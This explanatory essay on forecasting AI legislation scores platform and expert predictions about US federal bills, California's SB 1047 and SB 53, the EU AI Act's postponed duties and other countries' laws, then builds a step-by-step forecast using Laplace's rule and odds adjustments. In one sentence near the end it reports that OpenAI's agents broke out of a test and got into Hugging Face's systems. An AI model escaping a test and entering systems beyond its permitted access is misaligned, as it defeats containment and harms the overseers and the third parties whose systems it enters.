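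Wording accounts for some of the differences between platforms. In 2025 Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which bans publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. It is the only enacted law in Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026). RAND's question excluded the Act in advance by requiring a law with binding rules for AI systems or their development. The question also excluded executive orders, research funding and general privacy laws. A forecaster who gave a 65% chance of "AI regulation" could have been right if they used the term loosely enough to include the Act.

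Manifold's 15% forecast in October is harder to justify. Its traders may not have bothered to correct it, since betting an unlikely outcome down from 15% to 1% ties up play money for months and earns little.

### What the veto of California's bill showed

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety duties on the developers of the largest AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom had until 30 September to sign or veto it. The bill is a good test because forecasters openly disagreed about it and the simplest base rate gave a badly wrong forecast.

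Newsom vetoes about 15% of the bills that reach him. In *Why do people think there’s a ~50% chance that Newsom will veto*, an online discussion, one participant accepted that 15% might be too low for the bill under discussion but had seen no evidence for a higher figure except the market price. Another answered that Newsom wanted to be president, so he cared more about technology companies and national party leaders than state legislators did. Nancy Pelosi, a senior Democrat, had already opposed the bill.

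By 20 September, the Manifold market *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?* gave a 77% chance of a veto, 17% of a signature and 6% of the bill becoming law without his signature. Newsom vetoed the bill nine days later.

| Forecast | Chance that SB 1047 would become law | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Newsom's usual veto rate | 85% | 0.72 |
| Forecasters near the midpoint | 50% | 0.25 |
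| Manifold, 20 September | 23% | 0.05 |
| Last forecast on Metaculus | 1% | 0.0001 |

The last row comes from Metaculus' *Will California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), whose 118 forecasters had almost two months to reach the right answer, that the bill would not become law. The crowd beat the base rate for bills that reach a governor because OpenAI and Meta opposed this one, while most such bills are uncontroversial. A base rate for AI bills alone would also have pointed to a signature, since Newsom signed 18 others that year, according to MultiState's *California's Newsom Signs 18 AI Bills But Vetoes SB 1047*.

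The explanation based on Newsom's ambitions is easier to believe now that he has vetoed SB 1047. In the comments on Manifold's *Will California AI regulation bill SB 1047 become law this session?* (2024), traders disagreed about whether his veto message called for a broader or a narrower law. Newsom's objections in the message were that the bill covered only the largest models and that it covered them even when they did harmless work.

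In July 2025, traders on Manifold gave an AI safety bill in California a 47% chance of passing that year and one in New York a 63% chance. In September, Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53, which requires developers of the most advanced models to disclose their safety practices. New York's governor signed a comparable law, the RAISE Act, in December. The two forecasts score 0.28 and 0.14. A forecaster who always predicted no change would have scored 1 on both and 0 on every federal question.

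State legislatures produce far more laws than Congress does. In the autumn of 2024, MultiState was tracking 694 AI bills in 45 states, of which 90 (13%) had become law that year. Most of the 90 were narrow, so the rate overstates the chance that a bill like SB 1047 becomes law. But it explains why the same rule of thumb did so well for Congress and so badly for California and New York.

### Predictions that their authors graded

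The annual State of AI Report ends with about ten predictions for the next year and grades them a year later. It gives no probabilities, so its predictions can't be given a Brier score. State of AI Report (2026) counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 predictions since 2018. Its policy predictions up to 2024 did better than average, with three hits, two partial hits and one miss.

Only some of the policy predictions concern regulation, and the wording and grades of those are in State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026):

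- **2022:** an elected politician in Britain, the US or the EU would back regulating advanced AI laboratories like biosafety laboratories. This was a miss.
- **2023:** global AI governance would make little progress beyond voluntary commitments. This was a hit.
- **2024:** the EU would apply its AI Act more softly than expected, after lawmakers worried they had gone too far. This was a partial hit.
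- **2025:** President Trump would ban state AI laws by executive order, and the Supreme Court would find the order unconstitutional. This was a partial hit.

The only clearly correct forecast was that little would change. The prediction about the EU became more accurate after its deadline had passed, because in 2026 the EU postponed the main duties in its AI law. The report describes most of its misses, including this one, as errors of timing.

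The last grade looks generous. The order Trump signed on 11 December 2025 told the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws but did not ban the laws. It also left alone state rules on child safety, data centre permits and government purchasing. The Supreme Court has not ruled on it. State of AI Report's *Who Gets to Regulate AI in America?*, an essay written before the grading, said the prediction would count as a miss if the lawsuits did not reach the Supreme Court in time. They did not, but the report still gave itself half credit.

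### Strict Europe and light-handed America

Bradford's model suggests that Europe would adopt a binding AI law and Washington would not adopt an equivalent, which was still the case in December 2026. The model has been much less useful for predicting which duties apply to a company today.

The EU's bans on some uses of AI and its rules for general-purpose models are in force. The original proposal centred on duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed these duties to December 2027 and August 2028. On 30 July, Hajdari (2026) still reported in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* that the high-risk rules would become binding in August.

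The EU's reputation for strict regulation was a good guide to whether it would legislate, but not to when companies would have to comply. None of the crowd questions about the Act described above covered compliance dates, although those dates matter more to most companies.

In the United States, federal inaction left room for states to regulate AI. The House tried to stop them in May 2025 by passing a moratorium on state AI rules as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Crowd forecasts of the moratorium look accurate, but they probably came too late to show much about how predictable the outcome was. The crowd on Good Judgment Open's *Before 1 January 2026, will the US Senate pass "reconciliation" legislation* (2025) gave the moratorium 3%, a figure that had not moved for a month and so probably dates from after the vote. The crowd on Metaculus' *Will the One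 Big Beautiful Bill Act contain a 5+ year AI* (2025), which opened the day before the Senate voted, gave it 0.1%.

The "light-handed" label fits Washington less well than it did a year ago. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable shift in the Trump administration's stance after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. Administration officials had spent the previous months dismissing the security risks of AI and trying to override state safety laws. As with cryptocurrency, structural indicators did not predict the shift.

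In June a Republican and a Democrat in the House released a draft called the Great American AI Act, which would have suspended some state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the suspension covered state laws aimed specifically at developing AI models. Members introduced its successor, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The new bill would require independent audits and incident reports from the largest developers, with lighter duties for smaller ones.

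By mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The Senate had a bill requiring a "kill switch", a proposal to ban superintelligence and a separate safety bill, but none had a date for a vote (Stanciuc 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

By early December members of Congress had put forward three major proposals: a revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to the newsletter Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None would override stronger state laws, which had been a central aim of the federal effort in June. A persistence forecast, which predicts no change, has still not been wrong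 about federal law, but the proposals show that strict rules have some support in Congress.

### Would the EU's rules spread?

Data protection law had spread from Europe to most of the world, and many people expected AI law to follow. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* points out that EU policymakers deliberately used this idea when presenting their own laws. Siegmann and Anderljung's 2022 report, the most careful forecast of this kind, concluded that some of the EU's AI rules, but not all, were likely to spread through both companies and governments.

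Siegmann and Anderljung, like Bradford, expected companies to sell one EU-compliant product everywhere if keeping a separate version for countries with looser rules cost too much. That cost is high when complying means changing a system early in its development, and low when it means adding a notice at the end. They therefore expected EU standards to spread through medical devices and software for managing workers, but mostly not through the Act's outright bans.

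Among governments, they expected mainly those of countries that trade heavily with the EU to copy its rules, and they thought China more likely to do so than the American federal government. In June 2022, Alex Engler had predicted in a rival forecast for Brookings, *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, that the law would matter abroad but have only "a limited Brussels Effect".

| Siegmann and Anderljung's expectation in 2022 | What has happened since |
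|---|---|
| The US federal government will probably not be stricter than the EU | Correct so far |
| China may be stricter than the EU in some areas | China has added binding rules of its own, including on deepfakes |
| EU-style rules may reach American states, notably California | California chose a different kind of law; Colorado replaced its broad one before it applied |
| Countries that trade heavily with the EU will adopt similar rules | Norway is adopting the Act; Britain and Switzerland are not |
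| Companies will sell some EU-compliant products elsewhere | Little evidence either way |

Norway is weaker evidence than it looks, because its agreement with the EU commits it to adopting most single-market law. California's law differs in substance from the EU's Act. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and focuses on "catastrophic risk", a category with no direct counterpart in the Act, according to research that Schwab and colleagues summarise.

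*Burying the Brussels Effect*, an article by a researcher at the American think tank CEPA, found few imitators of the EU's AI Act in 2025. It attributes this to the Act's complexity and the cost of having products assessed before sale. South Korea's AI Basic Act borrows the EU's language of risk, but developers of "high-impact" systems file a review with a ministry, and outside certification is optional. The maximum fine is about €21,000, compared with up to 7% of worldwide turnover in the EU.

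Whether South Korea counts as a success for the 2022 forecast depends on which question is scored. If "likely" means 70%, the forecast's Brier score (lower is better) is 0.09 on whether the country would set special duties for high-risk systems and 0.49 on whether it would require outside inspections as the EU does.

Evidence on companies is also thin. Hajdari reports a Thomson Reuters Foundation study, which found that 47% of the companies citing the AI Act in their public disclosures are headquartered outside the EU. But of the 2,973 companies studied, only 13% had a formal framework for governing AI, and 53% of those cited the Act. That is about 200 companies, fewer than 100 of them based outside the EU. Many of these non-EU companies sell in Europe and have to comply there anyway, so citing the Act doesn't show that they apply its standards elsewhere.

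*A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) searched chatbot developers' privacy documents, which still use the vocabulary of EU data protection law. Only Mistral, a French company, explicitly cited the AI Act, and it did so in a supplementary document.

One explanation is that companies can limit their compliance to one market more easily under AI rules than under privacy rules. Once companies had rebuilt their data systems to comply with European privacy law, they had no reason to run a weaker system alongside. Under the AI Act, a company can often use the same model everywhere and supply the extra paperwork only in Europe. Schwab and colleagues cite this argument and the reply that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models applies to the model itself, which would be expensive to vary by market. Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and xAI have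 voluntarily aligned with parts of that code, according to Hajdari. If the EU's rules do spread through companies, the code is the most likely route.

Engler's forecast looks closer to events so far, but it is early, and data protection laws also spread slowly at first. CEPA's own article acknowledges that a scandal could lead governments to look for a ready-made law. Schwab and colleagues note that Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers in their sample.

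### Britain, Canada and Asia

Forecasting platforms have mostly asked about the EU and the United States. For other countries, most of the forecasts on record come from lawyers and analysts, who did not give probabilities.

Britain's AI bill has been delayed, as the data protection bills were. Chambers' *UK AI bill loading*, a guide for company lawyers, reported that the government had postponed a short bill to write a more comprehensive one, which might arrive as early as May 2026. In May, AI Governance Handbook's *International Regulation* (2026) listed the bill as due in the second half of the year. A forecast of no British AI law that year would have been right each time.

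Canada's government introduced an AI bill in 2022 that resembled the EU's approach. The bill died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025, though CEPA still described it later that year as one of the two closest imitations of the AI Act. The other, Brazil's bill, passed the Senate in late 2024 and was still pending in May 2026. These two cases suggest that a bill closely modeled on the EU's law is a poor guide to when, or whether, a country will have a law.

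Japan and South Korea, which Siegmann and Anderljung did not single out, both legislated sooner. Japan's law promotes AI and has no penalties. South Korea's took effect on 22 January 2026 and left many details to later decrees, as Moore notes in *South Korea’s AI Basic Act*. Vietnam's followed on 1 March and was the first comprehensive AI law in Southeast Asia, according to Intelligibberish's *International AI Regulation Tracker* (2026). CEPA had listed Japan among the countries relying on voluntary frameworks and did not mention Vietnam.

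### Forecasts still open

In June 2026, Polymarket's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?* (2025) showed a 35% chance. That was just the midpoint between buyers offering 20 cents on the dollar and sellers asking 50, and traders had exchanged only $14 in a day, so the price is weak evidence of the bill's chances. The market on California's SB 1047 had attracted $554,000, according to Struct's *Will California pass SB 1047 AI safety bill?* (2024).

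Octagon AI, a service that analyses market prices, reported a market probability of 26% that AI regulation would become law by 1 January 2027, and its own estimate was 32.6%. Its summary said that the market and the model both "expect" a law, even though both figures were below 50%. It also said that a comprehensive bill would have to pass a floor vote by mid-July, and none did.

Manifold's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* can resolve yes without Congress, because a presidential order that places a new safety requirement on companies would count. Its price fell from 37% in January to 26% in May. The odds varied by type of rule in Manifold's *What AI regulations will the US Congress pass into law*. In October 2025, traders gave restrictions on deepfakes a 43% chance of passing by 3 January 2027, a system of risk categories 29% and limits on very large models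 13%. That November, Manifold's *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?* had a federal law overriding state AI rules at 38%. With a month left before the deadline and no such law, that price looks to have been too high.

| Open question | Latest forecast | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| New US safety requirement by law or executive order (Manifold) | 26%, May 2026 | End of 2026 |
| US AI safety bill signed (Polymarket) | 35%, June 2026 | End of 2026 |
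| Federal law overriding state AI rules (Manifold) | 38%, November 2025 | 3 January 2027 |
| Federal law, regulation or order requiring safety checks (Metaculus) | 25%, October 2025 | 20 January 2029 |
| Number of listed countries restricting high-risk AI (Metaculus) | 7.72, June 2026 | End of 2029 |

The forecast chance of federal safety checks had been 35% in August 2025. The 25% forecast predates the announcement of Mythos and the three proposals now before Congress, so a company should not rely on it without checking for a newer figure. The same forecasters gave a 72% chance that new American law before 2028 would regulate powerful open-source AI more tightly than closed systems. That is hard to reconcile with the 25%, unless most forecasters expected the tighter rules to involve something other than safety checks.

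The last row comes from Metaculus' *How many of the following countries will enact a national-level law*, which concerns laws enacted before 2030 that restrict the deployment of high-risk AI. It is the most useful open question for readers interested in more than one country, because misjudging any one country changes the total by only one. Its answer will depend on details like those that made the platforms differ in 2025. For example, South Korea's law sets duties for high-impact systems without keeping them off the market, and whoever resolves the question would have to decide whether that restricts their deployment.

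## Building a forecast of an AI law step by step

The crowd forecasts in the last section came without reasons. Building a forecast step by step shows the assumptions behind it, so other people can dispute them. This section forecasts whether the United States will enact, by the end of 2028, a statute that imposes binding duties on frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models.

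### Step 1: fix the wording

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to a White House accord on AI safety, and in December 2026 they promised to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). No statute requires the companies to keep to the accord, so it is not regulation, and a report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) calls it "nonbinding".

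The question therefore needs a definition. Suppose the answer is yes if a federal statute becomes law by 31 December 2028 and places at least one enforceable duty on companies because they develop frontier models. The duty may be part of a larger law and need not have taken effect by then. The table compares this wording with a narrower one and with the RAND Forecasting Initiative's wording for 2025, which also counted laws that restrict how people use AI.

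| If this became law | Approval or safety standards before release | Any enforceable duty on frontier developers | RAND's wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SAFE AI Act | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI Kill Switch Act | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on one use of AI, such as companion chatbots for children | No | No | Yes |
| Research funding, or a law that only defines AI | No | No | No |

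*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes how the first three bills differ. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies and require models to meet federal standards, while the FRONTIER Act sets no binding safety standards. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to maintain a way to shut their systems down.

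A yes would be much less likely if the question asked whether the duties will apply by the end of 2028. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after enactment, so Congress would have to pass it by June 2027. Extending the question's deadline from the end of 2028 to the end of 2029 would noticeably raise the probability, because the next president takes office on 20 January 2029.

### Step 2: a starting rate from Laplace's rule

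The United States has never had such a law, and a base rate of zero would make one look impossible. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule that avoids this. If something has happened *s* times in *n* years, the chance that it happens next year is

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

The rule adds one success and one failure to the observed counts. It follows from assuming, before looking at the record, that every yearly rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

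Congress has gone eight years without passing a law, counting from 2019, when members introduced a first broad bill on automated decisions. The chance for 2027 is 1/10. If 2027 also passes without a law, the chance for 2028 is 1/11. The chance of no law in either year is 9/10 × 10/11 = 9/11, so the chance of a law by the end of 2028 is 2/11, or about 18%.

Counting from 2023 is just as defensible, because few people in Congress talked about frontier models before then. Four years without a law give a probability of 1/6 for 2027 and, if no law passes that year, 1/7 for 2028. The probability of a law by the end of 2028 is 2/7, or about 29%. At the extremes, starting in 1956, when the field of AI got its name, gives 3%, and starting in 2026 gives 50%.

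The length of a trial is a second arbitrary choice in the rule. Sevilla and Erdil's *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (2022) illustrates this with two seismologists who have seen no earthquake in ten years. One treats the decade as a single trial and gets a 2/3 chance of another decade without an earthquake. The other treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 11/21. Sevilla and Erdil recommend a formula that doesn't use trials. If an event has not happened in *T* years, the chance that it happens in the next *t* years is 1 − (1 + *t*/*T*)⁻¹.

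| Counting from | One trial per two-year Congress | One trial per year | No trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 17% | 18% | 20% |
| 2023 | 25% | 29% | 33% |

The starting date matters more than the length of a trial for this question. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* recommends averaging over several plausible starting dates when none stands out. Doing so here gives a probability of about 23%.

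A more serious criticism in the same essay is that the rule usually overestimates the chance of events that have never happened. With no data, the rule gives a 50% chance in the first year, but nobody in January 2019 thought Congress had an even chance of regulating AI developers that year. The remedy is to choose a more realistic first-year chance, an approach that Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains for forecasts of AI itself. If the first-year chance is 5%, the chance falls to 1/21 in the second year, 1/22 in the third and so on. The forecast to the end of 2028 then falls to 7% counting from 2019 and 8% counting from 2023. The starting date now makes little difference, but the 5% does matter, and it has to be estimated by some other method.

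### Step 3: a second reference class

The obvious place to look is the fate of other bills. In the Congress of 2023–24, members introduced 19,316 measures, according to Rogers (2025), and 274 became law, by Legis1's count, which is 1.4%. Other figures are higher because they count different things:

- The House alone passed between 8% and 14% of the bills its members introduced from 2011 to 2016, according to Brookings' *House Workload, 80th-113th Congresses, 1947-2014* (2017).
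- A reader's letter in The Washington Times, based on data from the tracking site GovTrack, puts the share of proposals that passed at 5.8% over 26 Congresses and about 3% under President Biden.
- Near 4% of bills with sponsors from both parties were getting through Congress by the spring of 2018, according to Quorum's *115th Congress On Pace to Enact Most Bills Since 2008* (2018).

If each of the three main AI bills independently had a 4% chance of becoming law, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.96³, or about 12%. The bills aren't independent, since Congress is unlikely to pass all three. Congress also often lets many bills fail and then puts part of one into a larger law, which the rate per bill doesn't capture.

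It therefore helps to ask how long a whole subject waited between its first bill and its law.

| Subject | First federal bill | Law | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy | 1945 | 1946 | 1 |
| Children's privacy online | 1998 | 1998 | Under 1 |
| Stablecoins | 2019 | 2025 | 6 |
| Spam email | 1997 | 2003 | 6 |
| Genetic discrimination | 1995 | 2008 | 13 |
| Labels on genetically modified food | 1999 | 2016 | 17 |
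| Human cloning | 1997 | None | 29 so far |
| General privacy online | 1997 | None | 29 so far |

That is six laws in about 101 years of waiting, which gives a hazard rate of 6% a year, or about 12% over two years. This matches the figure from the three bills partly by luck. Like other rates drawn from well-known cases, it is probably too high.

Congress passed the laws in the table either almost immediately or after more than five years. It has already missed the chance to act quickly on AI, unless a shock creates another.

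A bill can stall even after passing one chamber. The House passed the Clarity Act, a digital assets bill, but by October 2026 traders on Polymarket gave it a 5% chance of becoming law, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts the U.S. Clarity Act's odds of passage at just 5%* (2026).

Averaging the 23% from Laplace's rule with the 12% from other subjects gives about 18%. That is well above the 4% implied by the 2% hazard rate for rankings of Europe and the United States, but a higher estimate is appropriate for a subject with several pending bills.

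### Step 4: adjust for what is already known

The easiest way to adjust a probability is to convert it to odds, the chance of yes divided by the chance of no. An 18% chance is odds of 0.22. A sign that is twice as common before a law passes as before one fails doubles the odds. Nobody has measured these ratios for AI laws, so the factors below are judgements.

| Indicator in December 2026 | Factor | Chance after it |
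|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | 18% |
| Committee stage | × 1.2 | 21% |
| Party control of Congress | × 2 | 35% |
| A president opposed to regulation | × 0.5 | 21% |
| Polling | × 1.1 | 22% |
| Industry support | × 1.5 | 30% |

**Committee stage.** According to Saxena's summary, the eleven AI bills that had cleared committee by September seem to include one requiring incident reports and outside audits from advanced developers. Clearing committee would normally justify raising the estimate by more than a factor of 1.2, but every unfinished bill lapses when the new Congress meets in January 2027, and members will have to reintroduce it. The revised FRONTIER Act has also lost its Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, at least formally, and the SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer.

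**Party control.** Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 54 Senate seats and about 255 House seats, according to Mesa's *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (2026). From January they decide which bills get a vote. They will replace Speaker Mike Johnson, who said AI companies "can self-regulate", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Party control matters less for bills in general, since the share of proposals that pass barely changes when one party holds the White House and both chambers, according to the letter in The Washington Times.

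Most Senate bills need 60 votes to end debate, so Democrats need about six Republicans. One plausible candidate is Josh Hawley, who has a bill with a Democrat for federal testing of advanced AI. The two were pressing for a vote in September, according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Others are John Kennedy, who wrote a bill requiring an emergency shutdown button, and John Thune, who has been negotiating another bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Republicans have usually wanted a federal override of state AI laws in return for their votes, and none of the three main bills now offers one in full.

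In September President Trump called warnings about AI a "hoax". He had also promised to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost Congress (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes, and Democrats are far short of both.

The case for a factor closer to 1 is that his administration has already moved toward oversight. In June, an order asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release, as Cameron (2026) reported in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect write the administration's current approach into law. But an administration that gets what it wants from voluntary accords has less need for a statute.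 When the administration announced its industry accord, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

The forecast depends more on the effect of the president's opposition than on any other factor. It is 18% if that opposition cuts the odds to a quarter and 47% if it makes no difference.

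**Polling.** A Quinnipiac poll found that 91% of Americans want safety guardrails for AI, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). This doesn't help the forecast much, because it doesn't show which bill people want. A general privacy law has also been popular for decades without passing.

**Industry support.** Support from the industry removes one obstacle to an AI law but does not guarantee a vote. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described technology leaders asking for rules that Washington was not rushing to write. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since promised to campaign for strong rules. But *Kalshi’s Clout in Washington Grows as New Regulatory Efforts Languish* (Alfred, 2026) reported that rules for prediction markets stalled in Congress even though the platforms backed them. Thomas Massie,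 a departing Republican congressman, doubts that Congress will ever restrain companies that fund its members' campaigns.

The evidence probably supports no more than five adjustments. The factors also overlap, since companies may support rules partly because they expect Democrats to write them. A forecaster who distrusts all five adjustments should stay at 18%.

The other wordings need separate forecasts. If the law must require approval or safety standards before release, the chance probably falls to about 12%, because only the strictest bills would count. Under RAND's wording, it rises to perhaps 45%, since a law on chatbots and children would be enough.

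### Step 5: decide in advance what would change the number

Writing down the updates beforehand makes it harder to overreact to the news.

| Event | New chance of a law by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|
| Either chamber passes a qualifying bill during 2027 | 55% |
| Both chambers put frontier duties in their versions of the annual defence bill | 65% |
| Trump endorses a specific text | 65% |
| An AI system causes a disaster with many deaths in the United States | 80% |
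| Trump vetoes a bill and the override fails | 10% |
| 2027 ends and neither chamber has passed one | 16% |

The defence bill is worth watching because Congress passes it every year and it is awkward for a president to veto. Trump vetoed it in December 2020, but Congress overrode him.

Today's forecast must equal the average of the forecasts that might replace it, weighted by how likely each one is. If there is a 35% chance that a chamber passes a bill in 2027, that average is 0.35 × 55% + 0.65 × 16%, or about 30%, which matches today's forecast. A forecaster who expects every piece of likely news to raise the forecast should raise it now.

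Time alone would also lower a 30% chance over two years to 16% after one year without the event, if the chance is the same each year (1 − √0.7).

A new bill should move the forecast very little, because members of Congress introduce thousands. So should a new caucus, such as the one on AI safety that two Democrats and a Republican are forming in the House. Even alarming incidents should move it little, because they have had less effect than many people expected. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and got into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, but the Senate still blocked Kennedy's shutdown bill in September.

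### The EU's postponed duties

The same steps work for the EU, where the question is whether the postponed duties for high-risk AI systems will begin on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The wording needs care here too, because lawmakers could keep the dates but weaken the duties, and the answer would still be yes.

A suitable reference class is other EU laws whose start lawmakers had already postponed once.

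| Law | First date | New date | Did the new date hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurers' capital (Solvency II) | November 2012 | January 2014 | No, moved to 2016 |
| Financial trading (MiFID II) | January 2017 | January 2018 | Yes |
| Fact sheets for investment products | December 2016 | January 2018 | Yes |
| Selling insurance | February 2018 | October 2018 | Yes |
| Medical devices | May 2020 | May 2021 | Yes, with extra years for older devices |
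| Sales tax on online shopping | January 2021 | July 2021 | Yes |
| Goods linked to deforestation | December 2024 | December 2025 | No, moved to December 2026 |
| Companies' checks on their suppliers | July 2027 | July 2028 | No, moved to 2029 |

Five of the eight dates held, so Laplace's rule gives 6/10, or 60%. The last row biases this estimate slightly downward, because a law whose new date is still in the future can count as a failure but not yet as a success. Leaving it out gives 6/9, or 67%. The list covers prominent cases, so a full count might give a different rate.

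Whether a date holds seems to depend on the type of law. The dates that held mostly belonged to technical laws that needed more preparation time. Governments and companies wanted looser rules under the deforestation and supplier laws, as they do under the AI Act. The AI Act's standards and national authorities were also late. A reasonable forecast is about a 60% chance that the December 2027 date holds, and slightly less for August 2028 because there is more time for another delay.

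A second postponement would need a new law, and signs of one may come late. The European Commission proposed the first delay to the EU's deforestation rules in October 2024, and it became law that December, days before the duties were due to apply. The AI Act's delay took effect six days before the deadline it postponed. The absence of a proposal in the summer of 2027 would therefore not prove that the date is safe. If none has appeared by November, the chance that the date holds should be above 95%.

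### Does rapid AI progress make the past useless?

Critics of this method can object that AI has no reference class. Unlike AI, spam and food labels did not improve every few months or raise fears that they might escape human control. One reader of *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* similarly argues that, in forecasts of AI development, the rule treats each year alike while the technology keeps improving. If pressure for a law also grows each year, eight years without one are weak evidence about whether one will pass in the ninth.

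Recent events support this. Hashim and colleagues observe that politicians went from vague concern to detailed bills within a few months, and the administration reversed itself in less than a year. Forecasters who assumed that AI progress would return to its old pace have also made poor predictions.

The method can allow for a rising hazard, though. If the 6% yearly rate from other subjects doubles to 12% in 2027 and again to 24% in 2028, the chance of a law by the end of 2028 is 1 − 0.88 × 0.76, or 33%, close to the 30% from Step 4. A critic who expects a much higher chance has to claim that the hazard is more than doubling every year, which is possible but needs its own evidence.

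The objection also concerns the technology, but the forecast is about Congress, where AI bills face the same debate rules, vetoes and two-year deadline as spam bills. So far the urgency has led to executive orders and a voluntary accord, which a president can produce quickly, but no federal statute on frontier developers.

The critics have a stronger case about disasters. Congress passed the Patriot Act six weeks after the attacks of September 2001, and it decided who would control atomic energy within a year of Hiroshima. Faster AI progress could make such a shock more likely. Suppose there is a 10% chance of one by the end of 2028, with an 80% chance of a law if it happens and 24% otherwise. The overall chance of a law is then about 30%. Doubling the chance of a disaster to 20% raises it only to about 35%.

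The objection is stronger for longer-range forecasts. By 2035 AI could have changed what governments can do and what they fear, which would make a rate drawn from the laws of the 1990s a weak guide. A forecaster could reasonably rely on past cases for 2028 but move much closer to 50% for questions a decade ahead.
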